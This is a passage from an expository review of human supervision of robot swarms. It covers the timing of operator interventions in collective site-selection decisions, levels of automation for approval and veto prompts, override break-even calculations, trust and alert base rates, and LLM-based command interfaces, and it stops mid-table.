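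These results probably don't rule out beacons for best-of-n decisions. The beacons in the honeybee simulation expire within seconds, and robots sometimes ignore them, which limits the damage from a forgotten or badly placed one. Selection would also be harder to provide in a hub-based collective, because the operator has to know where the robots are, and those outside the hub are usually out of sight. The nearest equivalent to selection is a request such as investigate, which recruits whichever uncommitted robots are available.

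### How many robots, and for how long

An operator can influence many robots briefly or a few for longer. In *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* (2016), Brown, Goodrich and colleagues called the number of robots influenced "span" and the duration of the influence "persistence". They argued that every way of controlling a swarm has to trade one against the other.

They measured the trade-off by asking eight people to turn a simulated flock of 100 robots to a new heading. The participants could influence either 40 or 70 of the robots, which also responded to their neighbours. The flock turned at 3.0 degrees per second with 40 and 4.9 with 70. The researchers then fitted a formula for the time needed to correct a heading, where e is the error in degrees:

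- with 40 robots, time in seconds = 0.1723e + 10.468
- with 70 robots, time in seconds = 0.1347e + 4.5922

For an error of 20 degrees, the formulas give 13.9 seconds with 40 robots and 7.3 seconds with 70. For 60 degrees, they give 20.8 and 12.7 seconds. The number of robots multiplied by the time changes little between the two group sizes, from 556 to 510 robot-seconds for 20 degrees and from 832 to 887 for 60 degrees. Halving the number of robots would therefore roughly double the time over this range, though eight people are too few to establish an exact rule.

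The exchange stops working when the span is very small. Brown and colleagues also simulated switching a swarm from a flock to a rotating ring and back. When the operator influenced too few robots, or when those robots gave the operator's input too little weight, the swarm failed to switch even after 200 seconds of constant input.

The type of influence also matters. An operator who steers a "predator" that repels other robots can't influence many of them for long, because they soon move out of reach. If the operator instead steers a "leader" that attracts other robots, they stay close and the leader gathers more and more followers. Steering a leader works for a moving flock but turns a rotating ring into a flock. Giving instructions to a fixed group of ordinary members avoided both problems.

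A small span also takes up more of the operator's attention. In a later experiment, 33 people each supervised four flocks whose target headings kept drifting. When they could influence 70 robots in each flock and see 20, they kept an average of 2.9 flocks on course for at least half the time. When they could influence 40 and see 2, the average was 1.5. The experiment reduced both numbers together, so it doesn't show how much each reduction contributed to the loss.

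Brown and colleagues expect the trade-off to apply to nest selection too, but their evidence comes from flocks and rings. In a best-of-n decision, the spread of opinions changes the trade-off. The decide request begins with a span of two robots and needs no further input, because commitment spreads on contact and doesn't wear off. An investigate request has a larger span, but its effect can fade as robots abandon the target, so the operator may have to repeat it before the robots reach a quorum. A designer who offers only weak controls therefore assumes that the operator will notice a problem early.

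### Spoken, written and drawn commands

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-screen controls for directing single robots or influencing the whole group are still the most common. Since 2025, several research teams have tried to let people give instructions more naturally.

*SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) uses large language models to interpret commands that a person types, speaks or gives by direct remote control. It identifies what the user intends, adapts the command to the current state of the robots, and suggests which form of communication to use. A preliminary evaluation reported accurate interpretation and high user satisfaction.

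*CommandSwarm* (2026) puts more emphasis on checking the result. It turns speech or text into a behaviour tree, a branching plan that sets which action robots take under which conditions. Before the robots run the plan, the system screens it for safety, checks that it is well formed, and allows only actions on an approved list. The researchers compared eleven language models small enough to run on modest hardware, with zero, one or two examples in the prompt.

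In *Auto-HSI* (2026), a language model writes the interface. The user demonstrates a hand gesture and describes in ordinary words what the robots should do when they see it, and the system generates the code that runs on each robot. The prototype controls a group's shape and movement, and its developers leave fully self-organised swarms to future work. In *Freehand Sketching for End-User Programming of Robot Swarms* (2026), 20 students and researchers received brief instructions on using the drawing screen, then drew whatever formation they wanted the robots to take.

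These interfaces make it easier to express an instruction, but somebody still has to decide how strongly it should bind the robots. If an operator says "keep away from the north side", the system could place a repellent there for a few seconds, lower the value of every site in the north, or forbid those sites. All three are reasonable interpretations, but their consequences differ greatly if the operator is mistaken. Comparisons of language models and ratings of user satisfaction don't show whether people would notice which interpretation the system had used.

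A language interface for best-of-n decisions could show the operator the chosen control and its duration before sending it. It would also need to check whether the robots have gathered enough evidence about site 4 to justify a command such as "commit to site 4", because a list of approved actions can establish only that the command is permitted.

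## Judging when to step in and when to wait

An operator who steps in too early can stop the robots from finding a better site, while one who waits too long faces a collective that has already committed. The time for stepping in may be short. In the simulations by Cody and colleagues, an unaided decision took about two and a half minutes with M1 and just under five with M2, including the move to the new site.

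### What early input can cost

Soon after a search begins, the operator's map shows mostly nearby sites, because robots find those first and return from them sooner. Their estimated values are also unreliable. In the interface that Cody and colleagues built, a site's value appeared as soon as two robots that favoured it had returned to the hub, and it fluctuated at first because of the robots' measurement errors.

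A rough calculation shows how much a short wait can help. If the robots' 10% error is treated as a standard deviation of 0.1 and the display averages their independent estimates, then with two estimates per target, a target worth 0.9 would look better than one worth 1.0 about 16% of the time. With ten estimates per target, this would happen only about 1% of the time.

An early investigate request also occupies robots that could be searching. Four requests in the first minute would assign a fifth of a 200-robot collective to whichever target the operator saw first.

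A slow start can be useful. The honeybee-style process behind M1 and M2 delays a decision when all the known options are poor, which gives the robots time to find a better one. An operator who hurries them may get only the best of the poor options.

Early input does less harm when it carries information the robots can't get. In the threatened-base example, the operator gains little by waiting for better estimates of the exposed site, because those estimates will never include the threat.

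### How the chance to intervene closes

Commitment is hard to predict in Cody and colleagues' models because the quorum rule requires 15 matching messages in a row. If a share p of the messages in the hub supports one site, and the messages are independent, the chance that 15 in a row support that site is p¹⁵, which is about 0.5% when p is 0.7 and 21% when p is 0.9.

Because commitment spreads on contact, the operator should consider the chance that at least one robot in the hub detects a quorum. If the hub holds 20 robots (a tenth of the collective) and each receives 15 messages, that chance is 1 − (1 − p¹⁵)²⁰.

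| Share of messages backing the site | A given robot detects a quorum | At least one of 20 robots does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.06% |
| 0.6 | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.5% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 3.5% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 21% | 99% |

As support rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the risk of commitment rises from about one in a hundred to one in two. An operator who sees support climbing steadily could easily miss how fast that risk is growing.

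The chance also grows as the robots exchange more messages. At 0.7, ten such rounds would give a 61% chance that at least one robot detects a quorum. The real process changes these numbers in two ways. A robot clears its stored messages whenever it changes state, for example when it leaves to reassess its site, so it must receive all 15 during one stay in the hub. But it may also receive several messages from the same few neighbours, which makes long runs of matching messages more likely. The random walks in the hub reduce this effect by mixing the robots.

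The share of messages can also differ from the support the operator sees. When two sites, at 150 m and 350 m, have equal numbers of supporters ready to interact, M2's frequency factor gives the farther site 70% of the messages. Undecided robots may widen the gap. If 60 of 200 robots favour one site, 10 favour another and the rest are undecided, the leading site has only 30% support, but its supporters could be sending about 86% of the messages if undecided robots send none.

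This may explain why 30% support works as a warning even though the message rule has no fixed threshold. Cody and colleagues' interface outlined a target in blue at that level to show that the collective was about to commit. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler rule for the same kind of collective, in which the robots commit at 30% support and start moving at 50%. The volunteers in that study issued decide requests about 40 seconds after the 30% mark on average, so at least some decisions stayed open that long.

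Once robots have committed to a choice, the operator has few options, because none of the three requests is designed to release them. To stop a choice reliably, the operator has to act before commitment starts to spread.

Volunteers seem to have felt this pressure. They rated the time demands higher with M1 and M2 (11.6 and 10.9 on average) than with collectives that could not decide for themselves (7.5). Cody and colleagues suggest that people hurried to influence the robots before the robots chose for themselves. Practice may also have lowered the rating for the non-deciding collectives, because everyone used them last.

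Stepping in can also change how long a decision takes. In difficult decisions, operators lengthened the average time from 3.20 to 4.22 minutes with M1 and shortened it from 5.77 to 4.67 minutes with M2. A request to abandon a poor site that has taken an early lead can keep a fast collective searching, while extra support for a good site can spare a slower collective several rounds of recruitment.

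### When a swarm does better if left alone

When robots work independently of one another, researchers usually assume that a robot performs worse the longer its operator ignores it. "Neglect tolerance" is how long the operator can ignore the robot before performance suffers. A swarm doesn't always follow this pattern, because its robots may need time to respond to one another after a command. Researchers have found that a swarm can do better when its operator delays the next input, an effect they call "neglect benevolence."

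Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, looked for this effect in a search task. Twenty-one people each guided 40 simulated robots around a 100 m square containing 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the robots had to stay fairly close together. A worksheet showed participants which parts of the area contained many targets and which contained few.

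The operator could stop the robots, give them a heading, or tell them to adjust their spacing. Each robot misread the heading by a random amount, then corrected itself every two seconds by averaging its direction with its neighbours' directions. Each new heading introduced new errors, so the robots never had time to agree if the operator kept changing it. The spacing command pulled distant robots together and pushed crowded ones apart. If the operator gave this command too soon, the movement made it harder for robots to judge their neighbours' directions.

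Each operator completed three missions in random order. One had no communication delay. Another had a delay of ten seconds in each direction, so the operator saw the effect of a command 20 seconds after sending it. The third had the same delay, but the display also used each robot's current heading and constant speed of 0.5 m/s to show where it would be by the time a new command took visible effect.

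| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Target-rich area covered (m²/s) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands issued | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The delay reduced the number of targets found by about 16%. With the predictive display, neither the number of targets found nor the coverage differed significantly from missions without a delay. But coverage was still 16% lower, and with only 21 participants the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Walker and colleagues therefore went a little too far in concluding that the display removed the problem.

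The evidence for neglect benevolence comes from the last two rows. With a delay, people issued about a third fewer commands, and the swarm stayed better connected because each command had longer to take effect. Connection is one condition for success, but the better-connected swarms did not find more targets. The delay that made operators wait also left them with old information, so the experiment can't show whether a well-informed operator would have gained by waiting.

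Operators also chose different moments for the spacing command. Those who used it after most headings covered more ground with at least six robots, but their swarms strayed further from the intended direction. Those who rarely used it gave the robots more time to agree on a heading but covered less ground. Both groups found similar numbers of targets. A companion paper, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), describes the two strategies as different but equally successful. The best time to wait therefore depends on what the operator wants from the swarm, and it may differ from one command to the next.

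### Why the best moment can come later

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) defined the idea mathematically in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, by their co-author Sycara (2016), sets out the definition in four parts: the rules by which the swarm changes, a measure of performance, one human input, and a set of goal states. A state of the swarm is neglect benevolent if applying the input there would lead to worse performance than waiting would. The system shows neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

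When the measure is the time needed to reach a new goal, the condition is simple. Let R(t) be the time the swarm still needs if the operator gives the input at time t. The total is then

T(t) = t + R(t)

Waiting one more second is worthwhile only if it shortens the remaining time by more than one second. This can happen because the swarm is already moving toward the old goal, and its path may take it close to the new one.

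For example, one robot might be 10 m from its old goal. Its speed in metres per second equals its remaining distance in metres, so it slows down as it gets closer. The new goal is halfway along the line to the old one, and the robot has arrived when it is within 10 cm of its goal.

- If the operator switches goals at once, the robot starts 5 m from the new goal and needs ln(5/0.1), or 3.9 seconds.
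- If the operator waits, the robot keeps heading for the old goal at higher speed and comes within 10 cm of the new one after ln(10/5.1), or 0.67 seconds. The operator can switch then.
- If the operator waits two seconds, the robot has overshot the new goal by 3.6 m and needs another 3.6 seconds to come back, which makes 5.6 in total.

Nagavalli and colleagues proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems, in which the rate of change is a linear function of the current state. They also designed an algorithm that calculates the best time for the input. Sycara's slides extend the proof to all stable linear systems with fixed rules, a broader claim than in the paper's abstract. The slides also compare two inputs in a robot formation experiment, one given too early, at 10.0 seconds, and one given at the optimal time of 20.6 seconds. In another example, the swarm split after an immediate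 input and only four robots reached the goal, but all of them reached it when the input was delayed. Some deadlines could be met only by delaying the input.

The algorithm would be hard to apply to a best-of-n decision. It needs a known goal and a good model of how the swarm changes, while the operator of a hub-based collective may still be finding out which site is best. For that operator, waiting helps mainly because the robots discover more sites and measure them more often. Commitment also limits how long the operator can wait, because robots that have committed to a site may move the whole hub there. The robot in the calculation has no such limit because it can always turn back, losing a few seconds.

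### When more intervention starts to do harm

An operator who times one intervention well can still intervene too often. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2013) studied this in *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*, using a task where a swarm searched for targets. The robots could spread out automatically, or the operator could set their destinations.

Some human influence helped in environments with many obstacles and narrow passages. An automatic rule for spreading out may leave robots on the wrong side of a gap that a person can see on the map. After a certain point, however, more influence made the swarm perform worse. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* attributes the decline to operators who took so much control that the automatic behaviour could not take effect. It also reports that some operators let the algorithm move the robots, while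 others split the swarm by hand and guided the groups to different areas.

This study doesn't provide a fixed limit on interventions for other systems. The turning point probably depends on how complicated the environment is and how long the robots need to respond. Letting each command take effect before sending another would be a sensible starting point. In Walker and colleagues' 2012 search task, that meant waiting for the robots to agree on a heading. In a hub-based decision, it could mean waiting for at least one round trip, so that robots sent to a site can assess it and report back. At the simulated speed of 60 km/h, a round trip takes 18 seconds for a site at 150 m and 42 seconds for one at 350 m.

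How long an operator can wait also depends on how fast an instruction spreads. In one example from Sycara's slides, an instruction reached the whole group in 20 steps when the robots recognised that it came from a leader and passed it on. When they averaged it with what their neighbours were doing, agreement took 4,000 steps. An operator can give a fast-spreading instruction later, but the robots have less opportunity to correct it.

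### What the operator has to see

To judge when to step in, an operator needs to know which site is leading, whether its support is rising, and how close the robots are to committing. If communication is delayed, the operator also needs to know how old this information is. A ten-second delay each way would use up about a seventh of the time an average M1 decision takes.

People can get better at timing. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) asked people to redirect a swarm from one formation to another and compared their timing with the calculated optimum. Participants learned to come close to it, and displays that showed the robots' progress towards agreement more clearly could improve their performance. Sycara explains that such help is useful because people recognise a group by its shared direction or speed, and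 robots that are changing formation show few of these cues.

A hub-based decision gives even fewer visual clues, because the operator has to follow opinions rather than a shape. Roundtree and colleagues compared two displays of these opinions. One showed every robot in its position, coloured by state, which meant 800 moving symbols for four collectives. The other replaced the robots with one icon per hub. Each icon had four panels, one each for robots that were uncommitted, favouring a target, committed or moving, and a panel became brighter as more robots were in that state. Each target had a green area for its value and a blue area for its support.

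Twenty-eight people used each display, all with M2. They supervised four collectives at once and answered questions during the task, such as which collectives were investigating a target or whether support for it would fall.

| Average result | Individual robots | Aggregate state |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, all decisions | 75.0% | 88.4% |
| Correct choices, easy decisions | 81.4% | 94.4% |
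| Correct choices, difficult decisions | 66.2% | 81.4% |
| Decision time | 4.32 min | 3.97 min |
| Correct answers about what was visible | 58.6% | 91.7% |
| Correct answers about what it meant | 72.3% | 88.4% |
| Correct predictions | 65.5% | 89.9% |
| Overall workload (out of 100) | 62.1 | 57.1 |
| Time from 30% support to a decide request | 0.68 min | 0.65 min |

The gap in predictions matters most for timing, because an operator has to judge where support will be when a request takes effect. The aggregate display also did better on accuracy and decision time. The two displays hardly differed on the last measure, the most direct test of timing in the table. The aggregate display was more mentally demanding, with an average rating of 23.6 compared with 19.3, though its overall workload score was lower.

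Without an operator, the collectives were about equally reliable, choosing correctly in 73.7% of decisions in the simulations for the individual display and 74.6% in those for the aggregate display. Operators who could see every robot raised their collectives' average accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Part of the difference may have other causes. The two groups came from different universities and took part in separate experiments, with different software and monitors. The people with the individual display always used M2 first, while half of those with the aggregate display had already completed a 20-minute trial with M1, so they had more practice. The result still has some value because the gaps in awareness are large, but a designer shouldn't expect the same gain from changing the display alone.

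Operators could also make mistakes with the aggregate display. Their average rate of abandoning the highest-valued target was 43.6%, compared with 32.4% with the individual display, though the difference was not statistically significant. Roundtree and colleagues suspect that the shades of green were too hard to tell apart. Some requests to abandon that target may have been sensible, because operators also had to prevent two collectives from moving to the same target.

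Operators often opened pop-up windows to see support as a number. Roundtree and colleagues propose a label on the hub such as "F8", meaning that most of its robots currently favour target 8. An arrow or a short graph of recent support would also help, because a number alone doesn't show whether a site is gaining or losing robots. When communication is delayed, the display could also project support forward, as Walker and colleagues' display did with the robots' positions. A straight-line projection would probably be too low early in a site's recruitment, since support tends to grow faster as more robots join.

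The display should also show what has happened to earlier requests. Cody and colleagues thought operators may have repeated requests because they couldn't see an immediate effect. Requests to abandon a target were a particular problem because a few robots sometimes got lost when a hub moved and never received them. The target then still had some support, so the operator might ask again.

The aggregate display isn't the best choice for every task. Roundtree and colleagues note that in earlier research on moving swarms, abstract displays did worse than displays of individual robots when people had to guide a swarm to a place or around an obstacle. When they later compared models and displays for site selection, no single combination was best on every measure.

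### Four checks before stepping in

An operator can use these checks in order and repeat them as new information arrives.

1. Is the leading option known to be wrong? A low value based on many robots' reports is good evidence, and so is reliable information from outside the collective. A first impression based on two robots' estimates is not. If the leading site may well be the best, the operator should leave the decision alone and keep watching.

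2. Is its support still rising? If a poor site is losing supporters, the robots may be correcting the mistake themselves. If support has levelled off, they may be waiting for a better option or be stuck between two similar ones, so the operator should check whether any robots are still exploring. A poor site that keeps gaining support calls for the next two checks without delay.

3. Does the operator know something the robots do not? If they have no way to detect a danger, further deliberation won't make them avoid it, and the operator should act as soon as a suitable control will work. If the operator and the robots have the same information, there is a better case for waiting or for adding a little support to another site. An exception is a known weakness in the collective, such as M1's habit of choosing nearby sites.

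4. How long until commitment? The operator should subtract the communication delay and the time the request needs to take effect. If little or no time remains, the choice is between acting now and accepting the collective's decision.

In the threatened-base example, suppose that the display shows 40% support for the exposed site, up 10 percentage points in the last 20 seconds. If the operator expects commitment at 70%, 60 seconds appear to remain. A delay of ten seconds each way reduces this to 40 seconds. An abandon request reaches supporters only as they return to the hub, which could take up to 42 seconds if the site is 350 m away, so the operator should send it immediately. If the site is 150 m away, the last supporters would return within 18 seconds, leaving about 22 seconds to check the report of the threat. These estimates are cautious because the request may prevent a quorum before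 every supporter has returned. However, they are based on steady growth, and the operator has less time if support is accelerating.

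## Matching what the operator is asked to how reliable the system is

An operator who supervises several collectives can't make those checks for every decision. The system can prompt the operator when a decision needs attention, and the designer has to choose what the prompt asks for. Constant requests for approval waste the operator's time and make mistakes more likely if a collective nearly always picks the best site, but if it usually picks a poor one, a report after the move comes too late for the operator to stop it.

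### Four prompts and the levels of automation

The prompts below leave more and more of the decision to the collective, so they suit increasingly reliable systems.

| Prompt | What the operator does | What happens if nobody answers | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Chooses a site, with or without a suggestion | The robots wait | 1 to 4 |
| Approve | Accepts or rejects the collective's choice | The robots wait | 5 |
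| Veto | Has a limited time to stop an announced choice | The choice goes ahead | 6 |
| Report | Reads what the collective has already done | Nothing changes | 7 |

The last column uses Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale from 1978, as presented in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022). At level 1 the machine gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it lists the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. From level 8 upwards the operator may never learn of a decision, so those levels are unsuitable for an operator who is supposed to supervise.

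Approval and veto prompts can look almost identical on a screen, but they differ in what the robots do if no answer arrives. In the threatened-base example, suppose the radio link fails just as the robots settle on a site. With an approval prompt, they stay in the path of the threat, whereas with a veto prompt they move, possibly to the exposed site. The designer therefore has to decide whether a late decision or a wrong one would do more damage.

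A veto prompt also needs a pause before the robots commit, which their own rules may not include. In the collectives described so far, commitment starts to spread as soon as one robot detects a quorum. The designer would have to make the robots wait for a fixed time, perhaps 30 seconds, between choosing and committing.

The same collective can work at different levels of automation for different parts of its task. According to Rebensky and colleagues, Parasuraman and colleagues suggested in 2000 that high automation suits gathering and analysing information, while decisions and actions with serious consequences should stay at lower levels. A collective could search, assess and recruit without prompts and request approval only before it commits.

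### When inviting an override helps

Inviting an override gives the operator a chance to correct the collective's mistakes, but also a chance to reject good choices. Four quantities determine which effect is larger:

- r is the collective's reliability.
- d is the share of wrong choices that the operator catches.
- q is the chance that the replacement for a wrong choice is right.
- f is the share of right choices that the operator wrongly rejects. The calculation assumes that each of these rejections ends in a wrong choice.

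Without an operator, the accuracy is r. With the invitation, it becomes

r(1 − f) + (1 − r)dq

The invitation therefore helps when

(1 − r)dq > rf

and the two sides are equal when r = dq/(dq + f).

Suppose, for illustration, that d is 0.6, q is 0.8 and f is 0.1. The break-even reliability is then 0.48/0.58, or about 0.83. A collective with a reliability of 0.6 makes, on average, 40 wrong choices in 100 decisions. The operator catches 24 of them and corrects about 19, but also changes 6 of the 60 right choices to wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.73. If the reliability is 0.9, the same operator corrects about 5 wrong choices and changes 9 right ones to wrong, so accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.86.

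The break-even point is quite sensitive to how good the operator is.

| Illustrative operator | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|
| As above (d = 0.6, q = 0.8, f = 0.1) | 0.83 |
| Catches half as many wrong choices (d = 0.3) | 0.71 |
| Finds the right replacement half the time (q = 0.5) | 0.75 |
| Wrongly rejects twice as many right choices (f = 0.2) | 0.71 |
| Wrongly rejects half as many right choices (f = 0.05) | 0.91 |

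Cody and colleagues tested M1 and M2 without an operator, and every average success rate they measured was below 0.83. Based on the first row's figures, both models would therefore gain from an invitation.

The value of q depends partly on the control the operator uses. An operator can choose the replacement by naming a new site, whereas an abandon request leaves that choice to the robots. After an abandon request, a collective that strongly favours nearby sites may move on to another poor one, so q could be far below 0.8 even if the operator knows which site is best.

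The assumption about wrong rejections holds when the operator forbids a site, because if that site is the best one, it can no longer win. The assumption is too pessimistic when a rejection sends the robots back to deliberate. If the best site still wins in half of those cases, the harm halves and the break-even point rises to 0.91. The calculation also counts every mistake equally, so a designer who cares mainly about serious mistakes should weight each term by the value at stake.

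### Which prompt at which reliability

With two more made-up assumptions, the same arithmetic suggests which prompt suits which level of reliability. The first is that an operator who has to decide alone is right 70% of the time. The second is that people who can stay silent check less than people who have to answer, so an operator given a veto prompt catches 20% of wrong choices and rejects only 1% of right ones. The figures for approval are the same as above, and q is still 0.8.

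| Reliability of the collective | Decide | Approve | Veto | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | **0.70** | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.77** | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 | **0.91** | 0.90 |
| 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.97 | **0.98** |

On these figures, it is best to let the operator decide when reliability is below about 0.52, ask for approval between 0.52 and 0.78, offer a veto between 0.78 and 0.94, and report afterwards above 0.94. Nobody has measured these thresholds, and different assumptions would move them or remove one of the steps. A designer could replace the assumed values with results from a pilot study in which volunteers answer each type of prompt.

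If a person has to take responsibility for a high-risk decision, the system may need to ask for their approval even when this makes the result slightly worse. Reliability measured in simulation also does not account for threats that the simulation did not include. The operator should therefore be able to switch to a stricter prompt for a particular mission, such as one that requires approval for any site on the threatened side of the map.

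The operator also has to divide their time among requests. Four collectives that each decide every five minutes would produce an approval request every 75 seconds on average, and sometimes two at once. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which Cummings and colleagues estimated how many unmanned vehicles one person can manage. The estimate fell by 36% to 67% when they included the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator.

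### How reliability changes the way people check

The break-even formula treats the operator's error rates as fixed, but people seem to check less carefully when a system is usually right. In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) had 32 people supervise a swarm of drones on foraging missions. The swarm used what the drones had sensed to recommend whether to collect each potential target. The researchers varied how reliable these recommendations were and observed how people's trust and responses changed.

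Higher reliability led people to reject a smaller share of good recommendations but accept a larger share of bad ones, so both f and d in the formula fell. Reliability had no significant effect on how long people took to respond.

Hussein and colleagues also tested whether reliability affects reliance through trust, because earlier experiments had given conflicting answers. They compared each participant's behaviour across the reliability levels using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables runs through a third, and found that trust played a significant role. They conclude that trust can help predict how far people will rely on a swarm. The experiment varied reliability rather than trust itself, so it gives weaker evidence that raising trust by other means would raise reliance.

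These changes could shift the break-even point in either direction. At a reliability of 0.9, the illustrative operator lowered accuracy to 0.86. If growing trust reduced d from 0.6 to 0.4 and f from 0.1 to 0.03, accuracy would be 0.905. The invitation would then improve accuracy by only half a percentage point, which is hardly worth the interruption. A designer should therefore measure d and f at the reliability the operator will experience. Volunteers who practise with an error-prone system may check it much more closely than they would a good one.

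Trust can also come from seeing how a system reached its recommendation. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, varied both the reliability and the transparency of a swarm, again with 32 participants. Greater trust from either source went with more reliance and shorter response times, but correct rejections fell with trust based on reliability and rose with trust based on transparency.

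This gives designers a way to keep operators useful as a collective improves. Hussein and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary whenever people must take part in the swarm's decisions, especially when the swarm is highly reliable. The findings on trust are correlations, and accepting or rejecting a foraging target is simpler than judging a choice among several sites. Still, an approval prompt that says only "Site 3: approve?" gives the operator little basis for a decision except the collective's past record. The prompt could also show how many robots have assessed site 3, how the second-best site compares, and whether site 3 is the nearest. An aggregate display can provide most of this information.

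### Advice, consent and later correction with four drones

Rebensky and colleagues tested several levels of automation with the same task and the same reliability. Forty-one people each supervised four simulated drones that searched for soldiers and photographed them. The participants had to make sure that every target ended up with the right label (friendly, enemy or neutral), and then choose a route without enemies for a convoy. Each person completed a five-minute mission in each of four conditions:

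- In the manual condition, the drones found targets and the participant labelled them.
- With advice, the system also suggested a label, but the participant still had to select one and confirm it.
- With consent, the system had already selected the label, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- In the condition called "veto", the system labelled and confirmed the target itself, and the participant could review the label later and change it.

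On the scale above, the last condition is level 7, because the system acted first and then reported it. The experiment did not test level 6, where the system would have held the label back for a limited time so the operator could veto it.

The drones missed two targets in each mission and, when they supplied labels, got two of 24 wrong, so both detection and labelling were about 92% reliable. Participants knew to expect roughly 90% reliability. They labelled significantly more targets correctly in the consent and later-correction conditions than in the manual and advice conditions, and they reported less stress and a lower workload. Consent and later correction did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

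As the system did more, what participants missed changed in ways that average performance did not show. They left a larger share of the system's wrong labels uncorrected, and this share was largest in the later-correction condition. Participants in that condition also found the fewest of the targets that the drones had overlooked. The numbers who chose the wrong convoy route were very small: four of 41 in the manual condition, none with advice, one with consent and two with later correction.

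Participants rated advice the least effective arrangement, at 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for both manual work and later correction, and 4.1 for consent. A suggestion gave them more to read without saving them any clicks. A designer who wants the operator to decide might do better to show the evidence for each site than to add a recommendation that the operator has to copy by hand.

Asking for consent seems to have been a reasonable choice at 92% reliability, even though that is above the illustrative break-even point of 83%. People could enlarge the photographs and judge each target for themselves, so they may have rejected far fewer correct labels than the illustrative 10%. Rebensky and colleagues also cite a 2002 experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which asking for consent improved performance more than either manual control or full autonomy did.

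There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these results to collectives. First, an operator can correct a wrong label at any time but can't easily move a hub back once it has entered a threatened area. Second, the researchers removed six participants as outliers before the analysis because of their trust ratings or the number of photographs they took themselves. These may have been the people who relied on the drones far too much or far too little, which is the behaviour designers most need to know about.

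### Why alerts lose value as errors become rare

A system can alert the operator only to decisions that look wrong, instead of asking about every one. How useful these alerts are depends heavily on how often the collective errs. Suppose, again for illustration, that the system flags 90% of wrong choices and 10% of right ones.

| Wrong choices | Real alerts in 1,000 decisions | False alerts in 1,000 decisions | Share of alerts that are real |
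|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 360 | 60 | 86% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

When 5% of choices are wrong, only about one alert in three is real. The alert works just as well as before, but there are now 19 right choices for every wrong one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alerts than real ones.

An alert that is usually false can still be worth having. If the collective had an error rate of 5% and the illustrative operator (d = 0.6, q = 0.8, f = 0.1) reviewed all 1,000 decisions, accuracy would drop from 95% to 88%. If the operator reviewed only the 140 flagged decisions, accuracy would rise to 96%, because the operator would correct about 22 errors and spoil only about 10 correct choices. The collective is right in only 68% of the flagged decisions, well below the break-even point of about 83%. Once its overall error rate falls below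 about 2.3%, it is right in more than 83% of the flagged decisions, and having the operator review them lowers accuracy.

This calculation assumes that the operator takes every alert seriously. Bahodi and colleagues cite several studies in which false alarms reduced people's trust in a system, so the operator may not keep doing so. The calculation also assumes that the operator's errors are independent of the alert's. If the alert goes off because a site's value looks low, and the operator judges by the same value, both will tend to be wrong in the same cases.

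A stricter alert produces fewer false alarms but misses more errors. At an error rate of 5%, if it detected 60% of wrong choices and went off for 1% of right ones, about three alerts in four would be real. It would miss 20 errors in every 1,000 decisions instead of 5. Such an alert may suit a busy operator, as long as a missed error does only modest harm.

Bahodi and colleagues tested alerts in conditions almost ideal for them. Twenty-one people, mostly students, watched three or six simulated robots follow planned routes on a map. Every five seconds, a robot began to drift off its route. Six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the participant had already sent it back. In half of the two-and-a-half-minute sessions, a warning icon appeared beside a drifting robot's name, and in the other half people had to spot the drift on the map.

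With six robots, the median number that came to a stop was zero with warnings and two without. Warnings also made people react about two seconds sooner. With three robots, warnings made people react about one second sooner but did not significantly change the number of stopped robots. Even with six robots, warnings changed the final score by only about 170 points out of a possible 9,000.

The icon showed each robot's true state, so there were no false alarms, and people never had to wait long for a problem. The results are therefore weak evidence about an operator who sees a few alerts an hour, most of them false. But they suggest that people act on an alert without waiting to see whether the system will recover. With six robots and no warnings, a median of 18% of the drifting robots corrected themselves before anyone stepped in, compared with zero in each of the other three conditions. If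 the leading site in a best-of-n decision triggered an alert, operators might likewise step in while the robots were already abandoning it.

### When the collective loses robots

A collective may become less reliable during a mission because it loses robots. The operator would need to notice this and check it more closely, but it isn't clear that people do. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, 2021), 23 people worked with a simulated swarm of 256 robots that foraged for targets. One minute into each three-minute trial, the swarm lost between 5% and 50% of its robots. Participants could then change its heading once, whenever they liked, and earned ten cents for each target found.

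| Share of robots lost | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Intention to rely (1 to 5) | Seconds before changing the heading |
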